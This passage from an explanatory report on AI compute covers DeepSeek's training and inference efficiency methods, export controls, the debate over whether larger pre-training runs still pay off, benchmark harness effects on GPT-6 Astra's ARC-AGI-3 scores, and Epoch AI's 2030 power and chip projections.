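DeepSeek checked the method by training two smaller models on about a trillion tokens. Their prediction error stayed within 0.25 per cent of that of the 16-bit versions. With an error of about 1.9 nats, the difference is at most 0.005 nats, which by the Chinchilla formula would take 15 to 20 per cent more compute to make up. Even in that worst case, the method is worthwhile if the chips get anywhere near the theoretical doubling of speed.

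For V4, DeepSeek cut most of the experts' parameters to 4 bits. This saves memory, but today's chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek calculates that future hardware could do this a third more efficiently if chip makers design for it.

V4 also uses a newer optimiser, Muon, for most of its parameters. Unlike AdamW, which DeepSeek used for V3, Muon adjusts a whole table of parameters at once. The raw adjustment to such a table is usually strong in a few directions and weak in the rest, and Muon makes it about equally strong in all of them. DeepSeek's version does this in ten rounds. In each of the first eight, a direction of strength s becomes:

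3.4445s − 4.775s³ + 2.0315s⁵

If a direction starts with a strength of 0.01, the first four rounds raise that strength to 0.03, 0.12, 0.40 and 1.09. The last two rounds use different constants and bring all the strengths very close to 1.

DeepSeek credits Muon with faster and more stable training. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, reported in 2025 that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW. Muon became known through the NanoGPT speedrun, so at least one method from that contest has worked in a model with over a trillion parameters.

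### Spreading training over several sites

A developer who can't get enough power or chips in one place may want to train at several sites. All the chips in a training run ordinarily combine their adjustments to the model after every step, which requires fast links between them. Google said it trained the largest version of its first Gemini model this way across several data centres, using its own high-speed network.

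Other methods need much less bandwidth. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps. The sites then average their changes and continue from the result. With eight copies, the method matched ordinary training while sending 500 times less data. The models had at most a few hundred million parameters, so the experiment is weak evidence about training the largest ones. DiLoCo helps developers use chips scattered across sites, but it doesn't reduce the calculation required, so it doesn't help those who have too few chips.

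### The attention cache

When a model writes text, each new token has to draw on all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating calculations, the model stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token: a key, which it uses to judge how relevant that token is, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. A layer has many attention heads, which do this in parallel, and in the original design each head stores its own keys and values. Together these lists are called the KV cache. Its size for one token in one layer is:

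2 × number of heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

V3 has 128 heads with 128 numbers each, and 16-bit numbers take 2 bytes. Storing the keys and values uncompressed would take 2 × 128 × 128 × 2 = 65,536 bytes per token in each layer. V3 instead stores one list of 512 numbers, which it can use to rebuild the keys and values for all the heads, and 64 more numbers that encode the token's position. That makes 576 × 2 = 1,152 bytes, a 57-fold reduction. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) gives the same figures.

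Other developers had already reduced the cache by sharing keys and values between heads. Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, stores only eight sets of keys and values per layer. The table applies each design to V3's 61 layers.

| Design | Bytes per token per layer | Whole model, per token | A text of 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every head stores its own | 65,536 | 4.0 MB | 512 GB |
| Eight shared sets | 4,096 | 250 KB | 32 GB |
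| V3's compression | 1,152 | 70 KB | 9 GB |

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the original design would need more than six chips to hold the cache for one long text. The 57-fold figure is arithmetically correct, but few developers would still build a model this large with that design. V3's method makes the cache 3.6 times smaller than eight shared sets would. DeepSeek's paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) compares V3's 70 KB per token with 327 KB for a Qwen model and 516 KB for the largest Llama 3.1.

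V4 compresses the cache in another way, by merging the entries of neighbouring tokens. Some layers merge a few tokens at a time, score the merged entries with an index that takes little compute, and attend only to the best matches. Other layers merge many more tokens into each entry and attend to all of the entries. Both kinds also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed. DeepSeek estimates that, for a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of V3.2's calculation per token and 10 per cent of its cache. At V3's 70 KB per token, the cache for a million tokens would fill 70 GB, nearly all of a chip's memory, and a tenth of that is 7 GB.

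Compression shrinks the cache, but the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text, as *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) points out for sharing and for V3's method. If texts become ten times longer, a tenfold compression only returns memory use to its original level. Computation also keeps growing, because V4 still scores or attends to all the merged entries for every new token. The total work therefore grows roughly with the square of the text's length, though it is much smaller than it would be without merging.

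Leading US developers publish little about how they handle long texts, but outsiders can time their models. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, the wait before the first word of an answer grew with the square of the text's length for two versions of GPT-5.6, but almost in proportion to the length for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. This suggests that developers differ considerably in how efficiently they can process long texts. The timings don't show whether the cause is the model, the software or the chips.

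### Caching, speculative decoding and distillation

A server can also keep the cache after it has answered a request. This matters most for AI agents, which work through a task in many steps and send the history of their work with every new request. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology* describes a session of 20 requests, based on records of real programming work. In the last request, the model reads 234,900 tokens from the cache, processes 1,600 new ones and writes 390. Over the session, 92.6 per cent of the input comes from the cache, so the server has to process only the rest. DeepSeek stores V4's caches on disk to reuse them when several requests begin with the same text.

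Speculative decoding speeds up text generation. A model normally produces one token in each pass through its layers, and the chip often spends more of that time reading from memory than calculating. In speculative decoding, a small, fast predictor guesses one or more tokens ahead, and the full model checks the guesses in one pass, keeping those before the first mistake. V3 has an extra module that predicts one token further ahead, which DeepSeek added to improve training but says can also serve as the predictor. If its guesses were right four times in five, each pass would produce 1.8 tokens on average. Wrong guesses waste some calculation, but that is worthwhile when the chip has calculation to spare and memory access is slow.

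Distillation trains one model to imitate another, usually a small model to imitate a large one. The small model can learn from the probabilities that the large one gives to every possible next token, which contain more information than the single token that came next in a text. DeepSeek used distillation to give V3 some of the reasoning patterns of an R1-series model. For V4, it first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming. It then had a single model write its own answers and trained that model to bring its probabilities closer to those of the specialists.

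DeepSeek's smaller model, V4-Flash, did about as well as V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when it reasoned for longer, but it did worse on factual knowledge and on the hardest agent tasks. The extra reasoning also uses some of the compute that the smaller model saves.

### Chips that can serve more requests

A FLOP count can be a poor measure of how much work chips can do, because running a model depends so much on memory. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate based on an index that combines a chip's calculation speed, memory, links to other chips and support for shorter numbers. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined the index with chip sales data and found that the capacity to run agents had grown nearly twice as much as 8-bit compute.

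The Russian technology site iXBT describes the method in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once if each has 262,000 cached tokens and about 1,000 new ones to process. Epoch applied it to all the AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2025 and by the second quarter of 2026. Capacity for this kind of agent work grew 4.6-fold (90 per cent range 4.2 to 5.1), while peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. An average unit of peak compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before.

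Most of the difference came from Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100 and H200. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips provided about 73 per cent of the capacity for agents but 50 per cent of peak compute. They offered 2.7 times as much agent capacity per unit of peak compute as the other chips.

The index describes what the hardware could do in principle and leaves out software quality and the efficiency of particular models. When Epoch checked it against a real model, a leading Blackwell system ran Kimi K3 at about half the predicted speed. The growth figure is unaffected if every chip falls short by a similar proportion, but it is too high if software for the newest chips lags further behind. Epoch also expects growth to slow. Capacity per chip rose 8-fold from the H200 to that Blackwell system, but should rise only about 2.2-fold in the next step, to Nvidia's Vera Rubin.

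### What the success stories leave out

Developers have little reason to write about workarounds that failed, so the many successes in these reports support the track-record argument less than they seem to. Suppose teams try 20 ways round a shortage and 4 of them work. If they publish only those 4, a reader sees no failures, though the true success rate is 1 in 5.

Researchers rarely report how much compute they spent on unpublished work, but *DeepLoop* (2026), a study of transformers that reuse their layers, gives a figure. The experiments in the paper took about 3,700 chip-hours, and variants and tests that the researchers decided not to report took about 7,000 more. Roughly two-thirds of the compute therefore went to unpublished work. If the proportion were the same for V3, the project would have cost about $16 million instead of $5.6 million. A small research study is a poor guide to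 a large developer's budget, so this estimate only illustrates how much a final-run figure could leave out.

DeepSeek does mention some failures. Rescaling certain numbers in larger blocks made 8-bit training unstable, and an earlier design for the connections between layers often became unstable when DeepSeek stacked many layers. In both cases, it also presents the solution. Unsolved failures are more likely to appear in the press. In August 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei's Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia. Researchers have since had some success on Ascend. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of the finished V4 models on a large Ascend system, which is a smaller job than pre-training.

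Each developer chooses its own baseline, so the same cache can be reported as 57 times smaller or only 3.6 times smaller. The savings also overlap and can't be multiplied together. V4-Pro's calculation per token fell to 27 per cent and its cache to 10 per cent, but a server runs out of one resource before the other. It can serve at most 3.7 times as many requests if calculation is the limit, or 10 times as many if cache space is the limit, but not 37 times as many. Epoch's index has a similar overlap with these methods, because part of Blackwell's advantage comes from holding and moving large caches, which helps less when a model's cache is small.

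Efficient developers may also depend on larger models that other companies trained. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on the output of OpenAI's models. V3's $5.6 million also doesn't include the cost of the R1-series model that DeepSeek documented using as a teacher. Followers also benefit from knowing that something is possible. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro trailed the leading models by 3 to 6 months on reasoning. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) trailed closed models by 6 to 7 months on tests of hacking skill. A cheap model that matches last year's leader is evidence that catching up has become cheaper, but much weaker evidence that a developer could have reached the frontier first with the same compute.

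### Whether scarcity causes invention

Export controls look like a natural experiment, a case in which outside events restrict one group but not another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. If scarcity causes invention, Chinese developers should have found more ways to save compute.

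The experiment is messy because some restricted chips seem to have reached China anyway. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. DeepSeek also explains its methods in detail, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs secret, so outsiders can't count the inventions on each side.

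Scarcity doesn't seem to have been necessary for developing these methods. Google researchers helped to develop mixture of experts, the sharing of keys and values between heads, and speculative decoding. Meta researchers proposed the kind of multi-token prediction that inspired V3's extra module, and Muon came from a small group in an open contest. None of them faced export controls. OpenAI has used mixture of experts too. Its open model gpt-oss has 120 billion parameters and uses about 5 billion per token. *Buy versus Build an LLM* puts its training at 2.1 million H100-hours, not far from V3's total. OpenAI had published very little about its designs, which could easily give the impression that only developers with limited chips cared about efficiency.

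Scarcity seems to have influenced which problems DeepSeek's engineers worked on. They limited each token to four machines and reserved some processing units for traffic because the links between chips were slow. This fits the idea of directed technical change that Cunningham and colleagues discuss. Other Chinese developers also worked with modest numbers of H800s. MiniMax used 512 of them for three weeks of reinforcement learning on its M1 model, which cost about $530,000, and Baidu trained its ERNIE 4.5 model on 2,016. Epoch AI expects a chip shortage because demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. That shortage may also lead AI companies elsewhere to put more work into serving models efficiently.

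Chinese developers still want better chips. In the V3 report, DeepSeek called its fix for the H800's inaccurate addition "merely a compromise" and asked for chips that add 8-bit products more accurately, rescale small groups of numbers themselves and handle communication traffic without using up processing units. Nvidia has since added support for small-group rescaling in Blackwell. With V4, DeepSeek said that extra bandwidth brings little benefit once links meet its formula. It asked instead for a larger power supply, because a chip can slow down when calculation, memory and communication all run at full load.

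DeepSeek also wants more chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that its problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. China is also more exposed than the United States to disruption in the supply of semiconductors, according to research summarized by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

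## Observation of released models: did larger training runs give better models

Technical reports show how a developer saved compute on one model. Outsiders can also compare released models to see whether the largest training runs produced the best ones. They can test the models themselves, so they don't have to rely on developers to report disappointing results. But methods, data and compute all change from one model to the next, and the leading companies rarely publish how much compute they used.

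### The GPT-4.5 episode

In the autumn of 2024, headlines announced that scaling was dead. According to Transformer's later account, *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, AI companies reportedly weren't getting enough from larger pre-training runs to justify the cost. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the best-known advocates of scaling, told Reuters that the age of scaling was over and that everyone was looking for the next thing. "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever," he said. *Is AI progress slowing down?* quotes him as one of many insiders who had changed their minds, but considers it premature to declare scaling dead. In February 2025, an opinion piece in Fortune warned that scaling laws are only observations and might not hold forever.

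About a week after that piece, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model so far, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet (the informal name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet), a smaller model from Anthropic. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists the model's price as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which was 15 and 10 times the price of GPT-4o.

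GPT-4.5 looks better on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI gives it 137.6, about 3 points above the Claude model and the highest score up to then for a model that didn't use long reasoning. But smaller models trained with reinforcement learning had already scored higher. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reached 142.7 two months before GPT-4.5 came out, and DeepSeek-R1 reached 139.7 in January.

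### Whether GPT-4.5 fell short

Whether GPT-4.5 was a disappointment depends on how good a model with that much compute should have been. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, estimates this from Meta's Llama 3 family. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, so the methods behind them probably differed little. The post fits a trend between the models' pre-training compute and their benchmark scores, then extends it to a model with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the trend.

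A much larger comparison seems to contradict this. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025, excluding reasoning models. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, corrected for lucky guesses. They modeled the log-odds of a correct answer as a function of training compute, release period and developer, and attributed the remaining variation to the individual model.

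In this regression, ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 30 per cent to about 49, or a score of 70 per cent to about 84. The team then used the regression to break down the improvement from Llama 2 70B (30.2 per cent), the best model of the first period, to GPT-4.5 (84.6 per cent).

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
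| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| The developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| Features of the individual model | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

Relative to the regression's predictions, GPT-4.5 got much less out of its compute than Llama 2 70B did. The apparent shortfall (−1.3) is equivalent to cutting GPT-4.5's compute by a factor of about 44.

However, OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's compute. Mertens and colleagues used 10^27.6 FLOP, calculated from an independent website's estimates, and acknowledge that such figures are very uncertain. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, which Ord puts at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, it used about 2 × 10^26, a twentieth of their figure. With the same slope, this lower figure reduces the contribution of compute from +2.9 to +1.9 and the shortfall from −1.3 to about −0.3. Most of the shortfall in this regression may therefore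 come from the compute estimate. The lower figure is more plausible, since You told Transformer in 2025 that he didn't expect a new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

### Why OpenAI made GPT-5 with less compute

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably broke the pattern of roughly hundredfold increases in training compute between GPT generations. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. It also argues that the whole project, including experiments, probably used more, because OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from roughly $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

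One explanation is that more pre-training had stopped producing much better models. Grok 4 is the best evidence for this apart from GPT-4.5 itself. According to Transformer, xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but people didn't judge it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of CSET suspects that xAI tried to "brute force" its way to a result. If so, poor methods held Grok 4 back, and its performance is weak evidence of what better methods would have achieved at that scale.

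Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI had found a better use for its compute. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for all later training. The methods behind reasoning models then let developers gain at least as much from tripling the compute for later training as from tripling it for pre-training. In Epoch's hypothetical but plausible example, a developer who used to spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could reach the same performance with $20 million and $2 million, about a ninth of the cost. Epoch says its estimate of the saving is rough and varies with the benchmark.

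This doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 and get the benefits of both. Epoch says OpenAI was short of time. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of testing, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and good training tasks, which take time to write. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had expected a model called GPT-5 since 2023.

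OpenAI also had too few chips for a much larger run. Transformer reported that leaked data suggest GPT-4 took about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An H100 is about three times as fast, so a run with a hundred times the compute would need roughly 800,000 H100s for the same length of time. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. He thought a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips, and probably more. Such a run would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them to serve users and run experiments. He said this "would be pretty irresponsible". Even GPT-4.5 had been too big for any one of OpenAI's clusters. Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, said that it had to train the model across several.

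Finally, a large model is expensive to run. GPT-4.5's prices suggest that this mattered, but Epoch isn't sure how much, because OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a cheaper one.

These explanations are compatible, and all but the first imply that larger runs will return. Epoch cites an estimate that developers can increase compute for later training tenfold every four months. If that stage starts at 1 per cent of pre-training compute, it will use as much compute as pre-training within eight months and will no longer be a low-compute alternative. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless a shortage of pre-training data or reinforcement-learning tasks prevented this.

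### How fast capability has risen since

Models kept improving after the headlines. Epoch scales its capability index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A point has no meaning outside the index, but the 20-point gap between those two models gives a sense of how much a point represents.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
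| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

Epoch has since scored GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at 167. Epoch's trend line, fitted to earlier reasoning models, gave about 165 for that date, with a range of 162 to 171, so Astra's score fits the trend.

Epoch estimated in one analysis that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. A later estimate separates models by type and gives 14 points a year for reasoning models since September 2024 and 6 for models without long reasoning. Progress roughly doubled in speed in both estimates, but the first puts the change five months before the first reasoning model came out in September 2024. Either reasoning models aren't the whole cause or the data can't date the change that precisely.

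Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the speed-up more carefully. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data series and checked how well each predicted the later part. For three of four measures, two straight lines did best overall, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

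Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't trained models for such conditions. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Still, the result is a reason for caution, because the three measures that sped up mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and progress elsewhere may have been slower.

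One of those three is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In METR's table of January 2026, it was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though METR later corrected a modelling choice that had inflated recent figures by up to 20 per cent. Epoch found that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. In May 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. So the time horizon can show that progress continued into 2026, but not whether it has sped up or slowed down since.

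The prediction that capability would level off after 2024 was wrong. The narrower claim, that larger pre-training runs had stopped producing better models, is harder to judge from these trends. Epoch ends its line for models without long reasoning at GPT-4.5, because the leading models after that all used reasoning. Some of the gain on the line for reasoning models also comes from the compute used to run them, since five of the 13 models that define it are "Pro" versions, which use extra compute on every answer. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, scored 3 points above the ordinary GPT-5.5.

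### How much of the improvement compute explains

Mertens and colleagues conclude that scale explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. They estimate that training compute grew about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, while shared progress in methods contributed only a factor of 7.5. They suggest that progress at the frontier could slow significantly if compute stops growing so fast.

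The conclusion depends on the slope, which seems to be smaller for large models. The team split 122 models from major developers into two halves by compute. Ten times the compute added 1.10 to the log-odds in the smaller half but only 0.47 in the larger half. With the smaller slope, compute would account for about 1.7 of the 2.5 points of improvement, or about two-thirds. Returns may diminish faster than the main regression assumes, but the difference could also be an artefact, since errors in estimates of undisclosed compute make any slope look flatter than it is. Compute was still the main source of progress when the team repeated its analysis without the independent website's estimates. The data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, so the 80 to 90 per cent estimate doesn't cover the period when progress was fastest.

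Compute is a much weaker guide to how well any particular model performs, explaining 32 per cent of the differences across all 809 models. Even among models from the same developer and period, those at the 90th percentile made 41 times better use of their compute than those at the 10th. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the factor was 186. Some of this spread comes from specialisation, since a developer can tune a model for mathematics, but some must come from how well the developer carried out the training. Drawing on experience of training models, Beren (2026) writes in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* that it is true at some level that a bigger model with more compute will be better, but that getting this result is harder than people assume.

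### Hooker's case against size

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that size is becoming a worse predictor of a model's performance. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asked whether bigger is always better, because some regulations single out models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, concludes that it isn't, citing Llama-3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, which outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of its parameters. According to Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, she plots two years of submissions to a public leaderboard and finds that compact models regularly beat larger, earlier ones. She credits techniques that need little extra training compute, such as distillation, training on people's preferences and prompting a model to reason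 in steps. She also says that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training error, and that their predictions for useful tasks are "murky or inconsistent".

The ECI supports her examples where it covers them. Llama 3-8B scores 116.3 and Falcon-180B scores 111.7, although their uncertainty ranges overlap. A more striking recent case is Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, which has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token. It scores 144.0, about 6 points more than GPT-4.5 a year earlier. Some models trained with less compute also outscore models trained with more. The DeepSeek figures below use the six-FLOP rule, and the GPT-4.5 figure assumes ten times the compute of GPT-4.

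| Model | Estimated pre-training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 126.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.1 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | about 2 × 10^26 | 137.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (July 2026 version) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 154.4 |

The July version of V4-Flash scored nearly 17 points more than GPT-4.5 and also beat the April version of V4-Pro. If it started from the same pre-trained model as the original V4-Flash, it used about an eightieth of GPT-4.5's pre-training compute and a quarter of V4-Pro's. Leading American models show a milder version of this pattern. According to Epoch, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. One of them, OpenAI's o3, scored 147.1, or 21 points more than GPT-4.

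All these comparisons are between models of different ages. Among models that a developer released together, the larger ones nearly always do better. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 115.4 with 8 billion parameters, 125.5 with 70 billion and 129.0 with 405 billion. The score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder rose with each of its six sizes, from 87.3 at 0.5 billion parameters to 119.2 at 32 billion. There are small exceptions in 2026. For example, Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small scored 1.4 points higher than the full-sized Inkling, a difference within the margin of error.

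Hooker is right that you can't tell how good a model is from its size alone, and that a larger model's advantage disappears within a year or two. But her comparisons don't show that extra size has stopped helping, because the newer, smaller models also had better methods. Mertens and colleagues found that the training compute a major developer needed to reach a modest score of 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in their data, or nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. A frontier developer can combine the same methods with a large training run.

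As with V3's training cost, the table above leaves out the compute for reinforcement learning, for experiments, and for any larger model that served as a teacher or wrote training text. Developers now use far more compute for training after pre-training than they did when Hooker's examples were released, so a small pre-training run no longer implies little compute overall. Her own list of promising directions includes using compute when a model answers. Her evidence is mostly against making models ever larger, which is only one way to use more compute.

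### What is known about the models of 2026

A much larger run in 2026 with a known result would best test whether pre-training had merely paused. Some people claim there has been one. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, had written that pre-training was "just waiting" for the returns to reasoning to slow to the same pace, with each further gain requiring a multiple of the compute used for the last. In March 2026, according to the tracking page *GPT 6*, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company was training what he thought would be the best model in the world at its new data centre in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI has attributed Astra partly to large bets on pre-training, reinforcement learning and work on alignment.

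OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many parameters Astra has, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Outsiders also have no published compute figure against which to check Epoch's forecast for GPT-6. Companies' total spending on compute is better known, and it has risen very quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. But that money also pays for serving customers and for experiments, so outsiders can't infer the size of any training run from it.

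It is therefore plausible but unconfirmed that gains from pre-training have resumed. Astra's position on the trend line doesn't confirm it, because the line was already rising at the same rate when developers were mostly adding reinforcement learning.

### One model, two scores

Even with a published compute figure, it would be hard to tell how much of a model's improvement came from compute, because a benchmark score also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the harness can affect a score.

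ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores well if it finishes in few actions compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets Astra carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features OpenAI built for Astra, which keep its private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise the earlier part of a long session.

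Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the first harness and 99.9 per cent with the second. ARC Prize tried six settings for how much Astra reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
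| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With OpenAI's memory features, Astra scored 34 points higher at its lowest reasoning setting than it did at its highest setting without them. On the games it solved with both harnesses, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens with the features on and finished about 3.7 times as fast. Changing the harness is therefore another way to get more from the available compute.

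OpenAI had already shown the effect on an older model. In July 2026, it investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at these games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work the game out again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deleted moves with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent while using a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products work best with its own software, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra point the same way.

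TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7, which is still a very large improvement for a model released two months later. The other 37 points in Astra's headline score come from the change of software, which required no newer model or additional chips. The 55-point gap on the Standard harness reflects everything OpenAI changed between Sol and Astra, including any increase in compute, and OpenAI hasn't published enough for outsiders to separate these effects.

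## Supply projections: chips, power, data and money

Developers can keep using more compute only if they have enough chips, electricity, training data and money. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run these supplies could support by 2030. The largest runs at the time used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and their compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. Epoch AI concluded that a run of that size would probably be feasible, but mostly set aside whether anyone would pay for it.

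The forecast combines separate estimates of four limits. For power and chips, the team assumed that one developer could get 10 to 40 per cent of the supply for a single run lasting two to nine months. It counted chips in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total speed.

| Limit | Available to one run by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
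| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication delay between chips | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch expected power to run short first, followed by chips. More than two years later, there is enough data to check parts of the forecast.

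### Power

The team estimated the power needed by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 with its share of networking, cooling and other equipment, so the run needed 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But the team expected chips to do four times as much calculation per watt by 2030, 8-bit numbers to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, leaving about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 GW.

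The team's supply estimate starts with about 40 GW of US data centre capacity, which would reach 90 GW by 2030 if it grew 15 per cent a year. Other uses would take 60 GW and leave 30 GW for AI, of which the best-supplied company might use 8 GW for a single run. The 30 GW is a small difference between two large numbers, so it is sensitive to the growth rate. Growth of 10 per cent a year would leave only about 12 GW, and 20 per cent would leave about 60 GW.

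So far, AI companies have obtained power faster than the central estimate implied. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and some outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By comparison, all AI data centres in North America combined had about 3 GW at the end of 2023.

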